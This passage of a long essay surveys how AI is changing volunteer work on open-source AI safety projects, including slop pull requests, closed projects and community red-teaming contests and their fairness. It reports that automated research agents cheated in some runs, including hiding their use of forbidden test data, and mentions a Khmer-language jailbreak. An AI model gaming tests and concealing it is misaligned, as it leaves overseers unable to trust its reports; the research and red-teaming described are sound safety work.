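The 18.18% fall is relative. In absolute terms, the share fell by about nine percentage points, which implies that maintainers merged roughly 41% of one-time contributors' pull requests, compared with the model's prediction of about 50%.

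Most of the extra volume came from repeat contributors. Of about 520 additional pull requests a week, one-time contributors sent only 25. Kibana, a data-display tool made by the company Elastic, went from 364 a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, so it may account for a third of the increase. Many of the people behind the rise were therefore probably employees. The figures imply that one-time contributors added roughly one unmerged pull request per project every five or six weeks. That is a small increase, though the average could hide a few projects that were affected much more.

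Even a small increase can hurt a project with little spare capacity. In the earlier queueing example, a 6.8% rise in arrivals would lengthen the average wait from half a week to about three quarters of a week.

The merge rates in the table are also inconsistent with one another. The overall rate cannot fall by less than the rates for both one-time and repeat contributors unless the mix of the two groups changes, and that mix hardly changed. The researchers fitted a separate model to each row, so the predictions need not be consistent, but the discrepancy suggests that the estimates are much less precise than two decimal places imply.

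### Whether a cut-off at 2025 can isolate AI

The model has no comparison group, so its estimate of the 2025 change includes the effects of anything else that happened that year. GitHub grew quickly, and several of the people Afroz and colleagues quote blamed a weak job market, which encouraged people to collect contributions for their CVs. The researchers could not see who had used AI and acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes.

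As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. They found no significant effect for pull requests, so the method does not simply detect a break every January. They did find one for issues, so issues were already changing before 2025, and they treat those results with more caution. The number of issues had in any case fallen about 8% below the prediction, when they had expected it to rise.

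AI coding tools were also in use before 2025. The Reddit discussions include complaints about poor AI submissions from April 2023, so the "normal" years already contained some of these submissions, which would make the estimate too low.

Finally, a merge rate depends on the maintainer as well as the contributor. One maintainer told the researchers that the project closes anything that looks AI-generated. If many maintainers began doing that in 2025, the rate would fall even if the contributions were no worse. That would still be an effect of AI, but some of the people turned away would be newcomers who had written their own code.

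AI is probably the main reason for the fall among one-time contributors, because it is hard to see what else would have affected them so much more than regulars. But the 18.18% figure does not measure AI's effect. A better test would compare projects in programming languages that AI models handled well in early 2025 with projects in languages they handled badly. If AI was the cause, the fall should have started earlier in the first group.

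### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, relied on maintainers' own judgments of what was slop. They searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with a label or title such as "slop" or "AI spam", removed the false matches by hand, and had 1,786 left, the earliest from July 2024. Of these, 62 were opened in January 2026 and more than 320 in each month from May to July.

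Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any labelled pull requests, and two projects accounted for 42% of the total. One was Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open AI models, which many interpretability and evaluation tools depend on. The count is a minimum, because maintainers can also close bad pull requests without labelling them.

These pull requests were typically small, with 33 added lines in two files, and two thirds of them pointed to an existing issue. Maintainers merged fewer than 1% and closed half of the rest within about six hours. A rule against huge submissions would miss most of them. So would a rule that every pull request must mention an issue, unless a maintainer has to approve the issue first, as at HELM.

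In 439 cases the maintainers gave no reason, and in another 117 they said only that the work looked AI-written. These cases could easily include newcomers who write awkward code. About 4% of authors protested. Raskin and colleagues take this as some reassurance that maintainers are usually right, but it is weak evidence because a discouraged newcomer is more likely to leave quietly than to argue. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience demotivated them or put them off contributing.

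### When an AI reviews the code

Maintainers can use AI too. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, a tool released in February 2025 that comments on pull requests within minutes. They compared 689 maintainers who started using it with 1,902 who did not, in 3,937 projects written mainly in Python.

In the first month after adoption, people sent these maintainers many more pull requests. The number then dropped back to its old level and eventually fell below that of the comparison group, while pull requests from bots rose steadily. Most of these bots were simple programs, such as those that check whether a project's components are up to date, rather than AI agents. Across the whole period, maintainers with the tool reviewed about 10% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and each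 pull request received about 14% more review comments.

Xu and colleagues suggest that quick feedback drew people in at first, and that being judged by a machine then made them less keen. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. Maintainers may switch on an AI reviewer just before a busy month, in which case the initial spike would have happened anyway. The researchers also counted pull requests, not people, so the later fall might mean that volunteers left or that the same volunteers handed routine changes to bots. Human contributions did merge slightly faster with the tool, at a rate about 4% higher. The tool is a reasonable aid for small, clear changes, but it probably won't shorten a maintainer's queue.

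### Remedies

Afroz and colleagues compiled 11 remedies from interviews with 11 maintainers. They then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one.

| Remedy | Effort for the project | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automatic tests before review | Low | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs unread | Low | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their own code | Medium | 67% |
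| Requiring people to disclose AI use | Low | 63% |
| Asking for a plan or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
| Flagging risky submissions, for example by account age | Medium | 58% |
| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's plan before the code | High | 43% |
| Verifying identity or requiring an endorsement | High | 39% |
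| Spreading the sorting work among more people | High | 34% |

The low-effort remedies average 69% and the high-effort ones 41%, so respondents seem to have chosen largely by effort, which is understandable in people who are short of time. Afroz and colleagues worry that this leads to what they call a rigidity trap, in which a project protects its reviewers by turning away rough first attempts and years later has no new maintainers. The survey measured only which remedies people would try, but there is some evidence about whether several of them work.

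Disclosure rules have worked poorly as a filter. Only 14% of the contributors in Raskin and colleagues' sample had said at the start that they used AI, and fewer than 2% admitted it when a maintainer asked. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program cURL, added a question about AI to the form for reporting security flaws. According to the Linux news site LWN, honest answers stopped after three or four reports. He also banned people, but they could return the next day with new accounts. Disclosure rules mainly identify honest contributors, who will soon learn to keep quiet if maintainers reject them for disclosing.

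cURL's bounty for security flaws, which began in 2019, shows what money can do when submitting is nearly free. Afroz and colleagues report that the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that the payments would stop at the end of January, and by April, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he could write that the slop had gone. But the reports kept coming. According to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*, their number doubled again, nearly all showed signs of AI, and about 15 to 16% described real flaws.

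The end of the bounty may have driven away people who submitted reports on the chance of a prize, or AI models may have become better at finding flaws. Both changes happened within a few months, so it is hard to say which mattered more. cURL's users benefit, but twice as many real flaws means twice as many repairs, so better contributions do not help maintainers who already receive too many.

Since February 2026, GitHub has let projects switch off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators. A later option, described in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, lets maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once and exempt people they trust. GitHub quotes praise from three projects, which it presumably chose.

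A cap suits a project where a few people each submit ten changes, but judging by Raskin and colleagues' figures, this is probably not the usual pattern. The 1,786 pull requests in their data came from 1,074 people, most of whom sent one. Even a lifetime limit of one per person would have stopped only 40% of them, and GitHub's cap counts only pull requests that are open at the same time. A single project's cap also cannot catch people who spread pull requests across hundreds of projects, and GitHub is exploring controls for them.

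Contributors could do more of the work before a reviewer looks. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a template that makes contributors state how risky a change is and what evidence supports it. In a trial with 15 reviewers, people who had this material identified the right risk level in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 without it. The trial was small, but the difference was large, and it shows that the template makes a contribution easier to read. Because an agent can fill in the template, a completed one doesn't show that the contributor understands the code. To find that out, a maintainer still has to ask a question and judge the reply.

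The most drastic remedy is to restrict who can contribute. Ladybird, a web browser, no longer takes pull requests from the public, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex takes them by invitation only. Ghostty, a terminal program, lets people contribute once a maintainer has vouched for them. Inspect Evals also restricts contributions, using a list of approved contributors, although its maintainers have not said that AI was the reason.

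### Whether a project with agents needs outsiders

Some maintainers who use AI heavily have closed their projects to outside code. According to *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026), they reason that a stranger's fix has no value to the project if a maintainer can direct an agent to fix the bug in less time than it takes to review the stranger's code. They therefore think the project should accept bug reports and ideas from outsiders but write all the code itself.

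For most routine work, maintainers probably spend less time directing an agent than handling a stranger's contribution. They already know the code and can tell the agent exactly what to do. They still have to check the result, but they do not have to work out what a stranger intended, explain the project's conventions and wait for a reply. This advantage will grow as agents improve.

Outside contributors can still be valuable, because code was never most of what they offered. Occasional contributors write very little of a popular project's code, so maintainers who wanted only code could have stopped accepting outside contributions twenty years ago and lost little. They kept accepting them partly because a few of those contributors learned the project and stayed.

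Outsiders also know things that maintainers do not, such as which model a laboratory in another country needs to study. A closed project can still collect this knowledge through issues, as Robles and German point out, but outsiders can no longer improve the chances of an unpopular request by doing the work themselves. If TransformerLens closed and its maintainers had no interest in a particular model, someone who needed it could not offer a finished adapter. They could keep a separate copy of the library and have an agent maintain it, which is easier than it used to be, but then ten people might each fix the same bug in their own copies.

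The argument is weakest on what happens when the maintainers leave. Suppose a closed project has three maintainers, each with a 25% chance of leaving in any year, and nobody replaces them. The chance that all three have left is under 2% after one year and about 32% after four. The project would look healthy for a long time, particularly if agents kept the number of changes high, so a maintainer who closed it could reasonably believe nothing had gone wrong.

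Closed projects can recruit by invitation. Jonah Larson might well have been invited to join TransformerLens as a former colleague of Bryce Meyer, but Matt Fisher, who started at Inspect Evals as a volunteer, might not have been invited there. Robles and German warn that people tend to vouch for others like themselves, so a project that grows by invitation will draw its future maintainers from a narrower group. They want projects to plan deliberately for succession, but they do not recommend reopening to everyone, because the reviewing work would return.

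Agents can already do much of the maintainers' daily work and may replace them as well, but somebody still has to decide what the project is for, control its releases and answer for mistakes. Evaluation suites have a further problem, since the agent might come from a company whose models the suite tests. A project could therefore do without outside code only if its maintainers found successors some other way.

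### What is left for volunteers

Decompilers rebuild a video game's source code from the finished program. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that decomp.dev, a site that tracked these projects, announced in October 2026 that it was closing. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that a game of moderate size used to take several people years, and that recent AI models make the work much faster.

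Encounter objected to people copying unfinished projects and completing them with AI without contributing anything to the originals. The objection was not to AI as such. The site's progress bars had motivated volunteers when every fraction of a percent took real work, but had become a "hollow numbers game". In the longer statement quoted in VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter added that decompilation was mainly a way to understand how the games worked, which people who generate a playable copy in an afternoon do not learn.

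The same tools had delighted other hobbyists. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, described how a hobbyist named Chris used Claude to speed up his decompilation of the game Snowboard Kids 2, citing a chart from decomp.dev as evidence. Chris had chosen to use the tool on his own project, whereas the people Encounter describes lost their projects to strangers.

AI safety volunteers aim to make AI safer, so in principle they should be pleased if an agent does the work faster, whereas a decompiler may want to be the one who solves the puzzle. But many open-source contributors keep going because they learn from the work and enjoy it, and they could lose interest as the decompilers did, even if the work is getting done. The volunteers who care most about the cause may leave for the better reason that their hours no longer make much difference.

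AI agents have already outperformed people at some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten faults out of small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and sharing the results with each other. The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven faults for which people had ideas, the agents' best method beat theirs, after about six hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them.

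The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. Each agent used about $4 an hour in model computing charges, so five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the hardware for training. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. A volunteer who earns $60 an hour in a day job could cover the $960 with 16 hours' wages, and on this kind of problem would probably achieve more that way than by volunteering for sixteen evenings.

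The kind of problem matters, though. These faults already had tests, so an agent could tell at once whether a method worked, just as a decompiler can check whether the rebuilt code matches the original game. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, leave the search to agents, and then refine what the agents find. They also found that when agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Agents therefore need varied tests, some of them kept private, which volunteers can write.

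Somebody also has to watch the agents for cheating. The researchers caught it in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide that a method had used forbidden test data. An AI monitor read the code before each run, but people decided what counted as cheating. A volunteer who enjoys finding loopholes could do the same for an open suite without expensive hardware.

Agents have also made many volunteer tasks easier. An agent can write a TransformerLens adapter while the volunteer checks that the model's signals look right. People who cannot program can now turn an idea for an evaluation into a working draft. An agent can also explain what has changed since a volunteer's last visit, which should help dabblers who return after six months having forgotten how the tests run. cURL's reports suggest that outsiders with AI can find real faults at a rate few projects have seen.

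AI-written contributions most disrupt the tasks that maintainers set aside for beginners. Mentors complained to each other that people with AI tools were taking all the simplest issues, and a maintainer with an agent could clear the same list in an afternoon. Robles and German found that some projects now reserve such issues for people who want to learn. This makes sense if the maintainers count the time as recruitment. Leaving four small bugs a month to newcomers and spending an hour helping with each bug would take 48 hours a year, which is worthwhile if one newcomer eventually takes over the project.

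## Community red-teaming and the fairness of unpaid testing

Red-teaming is probably the easiest safety work for a newcomer to try, because looking for faults in a chatbot only requires typing, while fixing a bug in TransformerLens requires learning how the library works. It also differs from most volunteer projects in who owns the result. Everyone can use an improvement that a volunteer makes to an open library, but when she finds a fault in a commercial chatbot, the company that sells it benefits first and may forbid her to tell anybody else.

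### The DEF CON challenge

In August 2023, SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence invited visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas to look for flaws in chatbots. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight models, according to the organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. They could choose from 21 challenges on subjects from hacking to misinformation.

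The organisers' announcement, Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, reports 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, slightly fewer messages than its headline states. That is about eight conversations and 73 messages per person. The organisers also brought in 220 community college students. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) opens with one participant, Ben Bowman, jumping up when he tricked a chatbot into revealing a credit card number.

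The 2024 edition was harder. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, written by the winner of the prize for the best single submission, reports that participants had to find flaws that the model's documentation had missed. That probably suited researchers better than curious visitors.

### Gray Swan's arena

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs Arena, a website that offers challenges all year. The bigger contests have prizes, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have helped pay for them. Gray Swan published the figures for its first contest. Some of the figures for 2025, when it worked with AISI, come from *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues. The 2026 figures come from Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

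| Contest | People | AI systems tested | Attempts | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 631 | 25 | 100,000 | $40,000 |
| 2025 | Thousands | 22 | 1.8 million | $171,800 |
| Results published March 2026 | 464 | 13 | More than 272,000 | Not stated |

Arena had more than 6,600 members in October 2025 and now has more than 23,000, but these counts probably include everyone who ever signed up. At most 7% of members took part in the March 2026 contest, unless membership had shrunk since October. Participants averaged about 590 attempts, compared with about 160 in 2024. This looks much like Zooniverse, where a few keen volunteers did most of the work.

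Gray Swan tries to bring people back with practice challenges. Its *Proving Ground* promises new ones every Wednesday and a public record that will help people get hired. In October 2025 these challenges carried no prize money. The top ten entrants in the 2025 contest won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. In October 2026 the company relaunched Arena with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The security company CrowdStrike had opened a competing public contest with a $100,000 prize pool that August (CrowdStrike, 2026, *Agents of Chaos*).

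Gray Swan doesn't seem to publish how many people return from one contest to the next, so the evidence on why they return is mostly individual stories. Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer, told Forbes (*This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude*) that he began because he found it funny to watch models fail. After almost a year he had entered more than 1,000 challenges, earned $10,000 and come to see the testing as important. Ayla Croft describes competing through power cuts in Puerto Rico in *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*, an account of the first contest. The paper on the 2025 contest also lists an Ayla Croft as an author.

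### Why people red-team

The best evidence on motives is older. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They approached the people most active in online discussions, then asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm.

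Most of the red-teamers tested models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about harm. One wanted the public to see how quickly a clever opponent could break the models, so that nobody would believe the companies had them under control. Others enjoyed the attention a good example got on social media, or hoped somebody would hire them.

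The red-teamers worked in loose groups on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. One interviewee estimated that the active core was at most a dozen people on Twitter, who picked up each other's ideas in group chats like improv actors. They were careful about giving credit, and a blogger who had collected many examples insisted that other people had come up with most of them.

These interviews are better evidence of why people start red-teaming than of why they continue. The models were new and unusually interesting to play with, and the interviewees were enthusiasts who posted in public. Nobody seems to have repeated the study, so it is hard to say how many of the informal groups survive in 2026. The newer programmes discourage the sharing that held those groups together. Gray Swan forbids entrants to discuss their methods until it has awarded the prizes, and some companies require silence for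 longer.

### Distress

Red-teamers have to read whatever they persuade a model to write, and some of it is vile. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 whose jobs involved moderating, labelling or producing harmful content. Nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did red-teaming. Some people reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from acting against one's own values. One had read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers talk. People who were better at red-teaming could feel worse about themselves, because they had made the model produce the material.

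On average, though, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who worked with such content for longer stretches tended to sleep worse, but the correlation was 0.43, so this accounted for only about 18% of the variation in sleep quality.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming carries risks that content moderation does not, because red-teamers help create the material. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The participants showed signs of stress even though they knew she was not real, but they showed less stress when she communicated only by text, as a chatbot does.

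Pendse and colleagues propose remedies drawn from other professions. Actors have routines for stepping out of a role, which a red-teamer could copy by using a separate computer profile for the work and talking it over with others afterwards. War photographers learn to limit their exposure to disturbing images, as they would with radiation. These ideas are sensible, but the researchers argue by analogy and did not test them on red-teamers.

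Volunteers usually have less exposure to harmful content than professionals. The median red-teamer in Zhang and colleagues' survey spent 15 hours a week with it, while most people at a public event spend an afternoon, and volunteers can stop whenever they like. But everyone in that survey could get professional support such as therapy, whereas volunteers get only what the organisers choose to provide, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out. Someone who enters 1,000 challenges in a year may need more support than organisers provide.

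Organisers have known some of the basic precautions for years. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes how Anthropic warned its paid red-teamers about what they might see, let them skip transcripts during reviews, and paid for time instead of quotas because quotas add stress. A prize contest does nearly the opposite by paying only for success. How success is defined matters in unpaid work too. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes a study of people who tested models for stereotypes about their own group. Teaching them the purpose of the work gave them a sense of mission, but defining success only as collecting discriminatory answers was associated with more emotional strain.

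### Legal risk and safe harbour

Many AI companies' terms of service restrict the kind of testing that red-teamers do. A volunteer who tests a model without permission may lose her account and could in principle face a lawsuit. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre added the fear of losing the chance of a job at the company. Volunteers who hope for a career in the field have particular reason to worry about this.

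*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies voluntarily promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for doing so (a technical safe harbour). Longpre and colleagues examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

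US law offers some protection. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the main anti-hacking statute for good-faith security research. But a test for racial stereotypes may not count as security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer says that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

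HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report good-faith testers, to exempt them from terms that would restrict their research, and to speak up for them if somebody else sues. It covers only the company's own systems. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* has no provision for restoring accounts the company has already suspended, so it is mainly the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Adoption is optional, and the announcement named no AI developer that had adopted it, although Anthropic is a HackerOne customer.

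The largest developers have mostly preferred programmes that they control:

- OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March. It covers such faults as an attacker hijacking a user's AI agent, but excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of those, and its biology programme requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement.
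- Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across a wide range of prompts. Participants get free access to a model for testing, but may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

People who apply and are accepted have fairly clear permission to test, but everyone else still depends on companies choosing not to act against them. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. The figures cover bans for any reason, and Anthropic does not say how many of the banned users were testers.

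### The exploitation argument

Critics can object to unpaid red-teaming even when it is safe and legal. Their argument has four premises:

1. Volunteers create value by finding faults in commercial models.
2. Wealthy companies capture most of that value.
3. The volunteers could not bargain over the terms.
4. It is unfair for one party to capture most of the value that others create when those others could not bargain.

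The first premise is true of volunteers as a group. Entrants to the 2025 contest succeeded more than 60,000 times, and Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises Arena to AI companies as a source of discoveries that their own teams can't make. Some of this value comes from who the volunteers are. IMDA reports that in one comparison from the Singapore challenge, English-speaking participants needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to succeed, while a simple question in Khmer worked at once. Individual contributions vary widely, though, since about 97% of the attempts in the 2025 contest failed.

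The second premise is plausible but hard to measure. The 2025 prize pool came to about ten cents per attempt. If an attempt took two minutes, which is only a guess, entrants as a group earned less than $3 an hour. Gray Swan has raised $40 million, but its investors were also backing its automated testing and monitoring products. Nobody seems to have estimated what a typical finding is worth to the company whose model it improves, or how much of the benefit goes to the model's users.

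The third premise is mostly right about the terms. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion which jailbreaks deserve payment, and may use whatever participants submit indefinitely "without further obligation to Participant". HackerOne's statement lists withholding a finding until somebody pays as a possible sign of bad faith, so a tester who tried to bargain might lose her legal protection. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now uses an automated attacker on its own models, so companies also have a growing alternative to human testers. But hobbyists can leave without losing income, unlike factory workers who need their wages, though those who hope the company will hire them are less free to go.

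The fourth premise is too broad. Many companies use TransformerLens without paying Jonah Larson or negotiating with him, and this does not seem obviously unfair, because the library's open licence gives everyone the same right to use it. The complaint is stronger when a company keeps an unpaid person's finding to itself and forbids that person to publish it.

### Consent, enjoyment, public benefit and prizes

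Volunteers can agree to unpaid red-teaming and still get less than a fair share of the benefits, because people often accept poor terms when no better ones are on offer. Their consent shows that nobody forced them. That matters a great deal, provided that organisers have warned them about disturbing content and told them who will use their work.

The second reply is that volunteers enjoy the work, and Inie and colleagues' interviews support it. Someone who spends an evening laughing at a chatbot's mistakes has already gained something. But musicians enjoy playing too, and a concert hall that sold out because of them would not usually cite their enjoyment as a reason to keep all the ticket money. Enjoyment makes it less likely that volunteers lose out overall, but it doesn't determine how to divide a large gain. The reply also applies poorly to volunteers who find the material upsetting and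 continue out of duty.

Third, the public benefits when a company fixes a dangerous fault. Contests can also inform governments. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, worked with Gray Swan on one, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such contests as a unique way to assess how well AI systems withstand attack. These benefits are a good reason to volunteer, but they are a good reason not to pay volunteers only if payment would reduce them.

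Finally, defenders can point to prizes. Gray Swan paid 161 of the thousands who entered in 2025, so even if only 2,000 people took part, about 92% got nothing. A contest can still be fair to the losers if they knew the odds, as most probably did. Prizes might also make the work less enjoyable for some people, though Bettridge's interest seems to have grown while he was earning.

### A hard case

Suppose a Khmer-speaking nurse spends ten evenings testing a commercial medical chatbot. She finds that it recommends dangerous doses when asked in Khmer and reports this to the company, which thanks her. The company corrects the fault, adds her conversations to its training data, and wins a contract with a hospital group that treats many Khmer speakers. Several patients avoid serious harm.

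The nurse created value and the company got much of it, though the patients probably gained more. She had very little bargaining power because her only threat was to leave patients in danger, and she cared about them too much to make it. A tester who didn't care could have held out for money. Her concern for the public let the company get her work cheaply. A volunteer who believes that AI could kill everyone is in a similar position.

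The volunteer consented to report the fault, but she can still complain that the arrangement was unfair, because she did not agree to any division of the gains. The argument that volunteers are rewarded by enjoying the work hardly applies to her. The benefit to the public was a good reason to report the fault, but it does not justify leaving her unpaid, since paying her for thirty hours' work would not have put any patient at greater risk.

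The company's best defence for not paying is that rewards can attract many worthless reports, as cURL's experience suggests, and these might bury the next nurse's warning. That is a valid reason not to promise money to every stranger, although a large company can hire more reviewers than a volunteer project can. But it doesn't justify withholding things that cost very little, such as public credit, legal protection, an account of what the company changed, and permission to publish once patients are safe. If the company refuses even these, it has treated the nurse unfairly, although she was still right to report the fault.

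The exploitation argument therefore succeeds against this company but not against the DEF CON event, where people like Bowman gave up part of a weekend for fun and the organisers published the findings. The nurse's case would be worse if the company had made her sign a permanent non-disclosure agreement. She could not then warn hospitals that used a rival chatbot with the same fault, and the company could no longer defend the arrangement by appealing to the public benefit.

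## Why volunteers leave, and when leaving is burnout

A volunteer who thinks a company has treated her unfairly may stop testing its chatbots. Others stop because they have a baby, start a new job, finish what they came to do, or can no longer face the work. For the first few months after they stop, their public records look much the same, but a maintainer should respond differently depending on the reason.

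Volunteers stop in three main ways. Some pause and intend to come back, some plan their exit and tell the others, and some do a little less each month without ever deciding to leave. Burnout can cause any of these, but many volunteers stop without being burned out.

| | What the volunteer does | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops for a while and means to return | A friendly message, and instructions that still work |
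| Planned exit | Decides to leave and says so | Time to hand the work over |
| Gradual fading | Does less and less without deciding anything | A smaller task, or an easy way to give a task back |
| Burnout | Withdraws because the work has exhausted them | Fewer demands, and no pressure to return soon |

### Pauses

Six open-source developers describe their own breaks and other people's in *Why do developers take breaks from contributing to OSS projects?* (Iaffaldano et al., 2019). One had emailed the community to say exams would take up the next few weeks. Another had submitted about 60 changes without a reply and had decided not to put in more time for now. A third still liked the software but disagreed with the people running the project, and said, "if someone wakes me up, I will return contributing."

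Much the same team later measured how often this happens among 538 core developers in 18 organisations on GitHub (Calefato, Gerosa and colleagues, 2021, *Will You Come Back to Contribute?*). They counted a gap in a developer's contributions as a break only if it was far longer than that person's usual gaps. Six weeks without a contribution might count as a break for somebody who contributes every day, but not for somebody who contributes every other month.

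Every developer had taken at least one break, and about 45% had left a project for a year or more. Those who paused had roughly a 35 to 55% chance of becoming active again, but after a year away the chance fell to between 21 and 26%. So a maintainer who wants somebody back would probably do better to write within the first year, though a later message may still work. These were core developers, some of them presumably paid, so the figures may be too optimistic for volunteers.

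The researchers originally called people who stopped writing code "sleeping" and those who disappeared "dead". Developers objected to both words. Some people labeled "sleeping" were busy managing the project, and some labeled "dead" later came back. The final model has a separate category for people who no longer write code but still review it or answer questions. An AI safety project that tracked only code would wrongly count these people as lost.

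### The reasons people give

The best-known study of why established contributors leave free and open-source software (FLOSS) is *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?* by Miller, Widder and colleagues. They found 702 people who had each saved at least 100 changes in three consecutive half-years and then almost none in the next. They emailed each person one open question about why they had stopped, and 151 answered.

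About seven in ten gave at least one reason related to work or study. The most common reason was a new job that did not support open-source work, which 37 people mentioned. Another 25 had changed role or project, 24 had lost interest, 23 lacked time for personal reasons, and 16 felt they had too little support from other contributors.

Among people who worked mainly in office hours, who were more likely to be paid, 19% cited leaving a job in which they contributed to open source. None of the people who worked mainly at night and at weekends, who were more likely to be volunteers, gave that reason. They most often gave social reasons, a category that includes losing interest, having no personal time and lacking support. The groups were small, and Miller and colleagues ask readers not to draw firm statistical conclusions from them.

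They also compared 103 of the people who had left with 103 similar contributors who had stayed. Among people who worked mainly at night and at weekends, starting or leaving a job or a course within the past year multiplied the risk of stopping by 2.48. The estimates imply a multiplier of about 1.4 for those who worked mainly during office hours, though the difference between the groups could easily be chance. If it is real, it makes sense, because volunteers' free evenings depend on the demands of their day job.

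Science software, which is probably closer to interpretability libraries, gives a slightly different picture. In *Advancing Sustainable Communities in Scientific OSS*, Sun, Patil and colleagues (2025) wrote to people who had contributed code to Astropy, a family of software packages for astronomers, but had not done so for at least 100 days and were still active in other open-source projects. Of the 80 who answered, 53 had moved on to other things, for example because they had changed research topic, graduated or left academia. Another 15 said the software was stable and already did what they needed, but they were still open to contributing. Nine had only ever come for a single occasion, and one left because of a conflict.

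About two thirds of the 80 respondents had started contributing because they needed the software for their own research, study or hobby. One remarked that keeping people in such a project depends on keeping researchers in their field. The same must be true of a researcher who adds a model to TransformerLens for one paper. When the paper is finished, she has done what she came to do and no longer needs the library. If she leaves then, the maintainers have nothing to fix, though they might let her know if a later release breaks her code.

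*How to Sustain a Scientific Open-Source Software Ecosystem* (Sun, Patil and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same research, includes interviews with 11 core contributors, who described a less happy kind of exit. Some scientists reacted badly to requests to tidy up their code and disappeared, leaving the pull request "there to rot". A software engineer then had to finish the work or ignore it. Several interviewees also knew of contributors who never learned why their work had stalled, which tends to drive people away.

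Neither survey provides much evidence about burnout. The Astropy researchers invited only people who were still active elsewhere, so they missed anybody who had given up open source altogether. Miller and colleagues did reach such people, but an exhausted person may not answer an email about the work that exhausted them. Those who do answer may write "no time" or "lost interest" because it is easier to say, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give socially acceptable reasons. They also quote a retired developer who blamed "working long hours for endless months" in a blog post, so some of the people in these tables may well have burned out.

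### Fading

Some of EleutherAI's early volunteers faded, and their late or missing work slowed projects down, as Phang and colleagues write.

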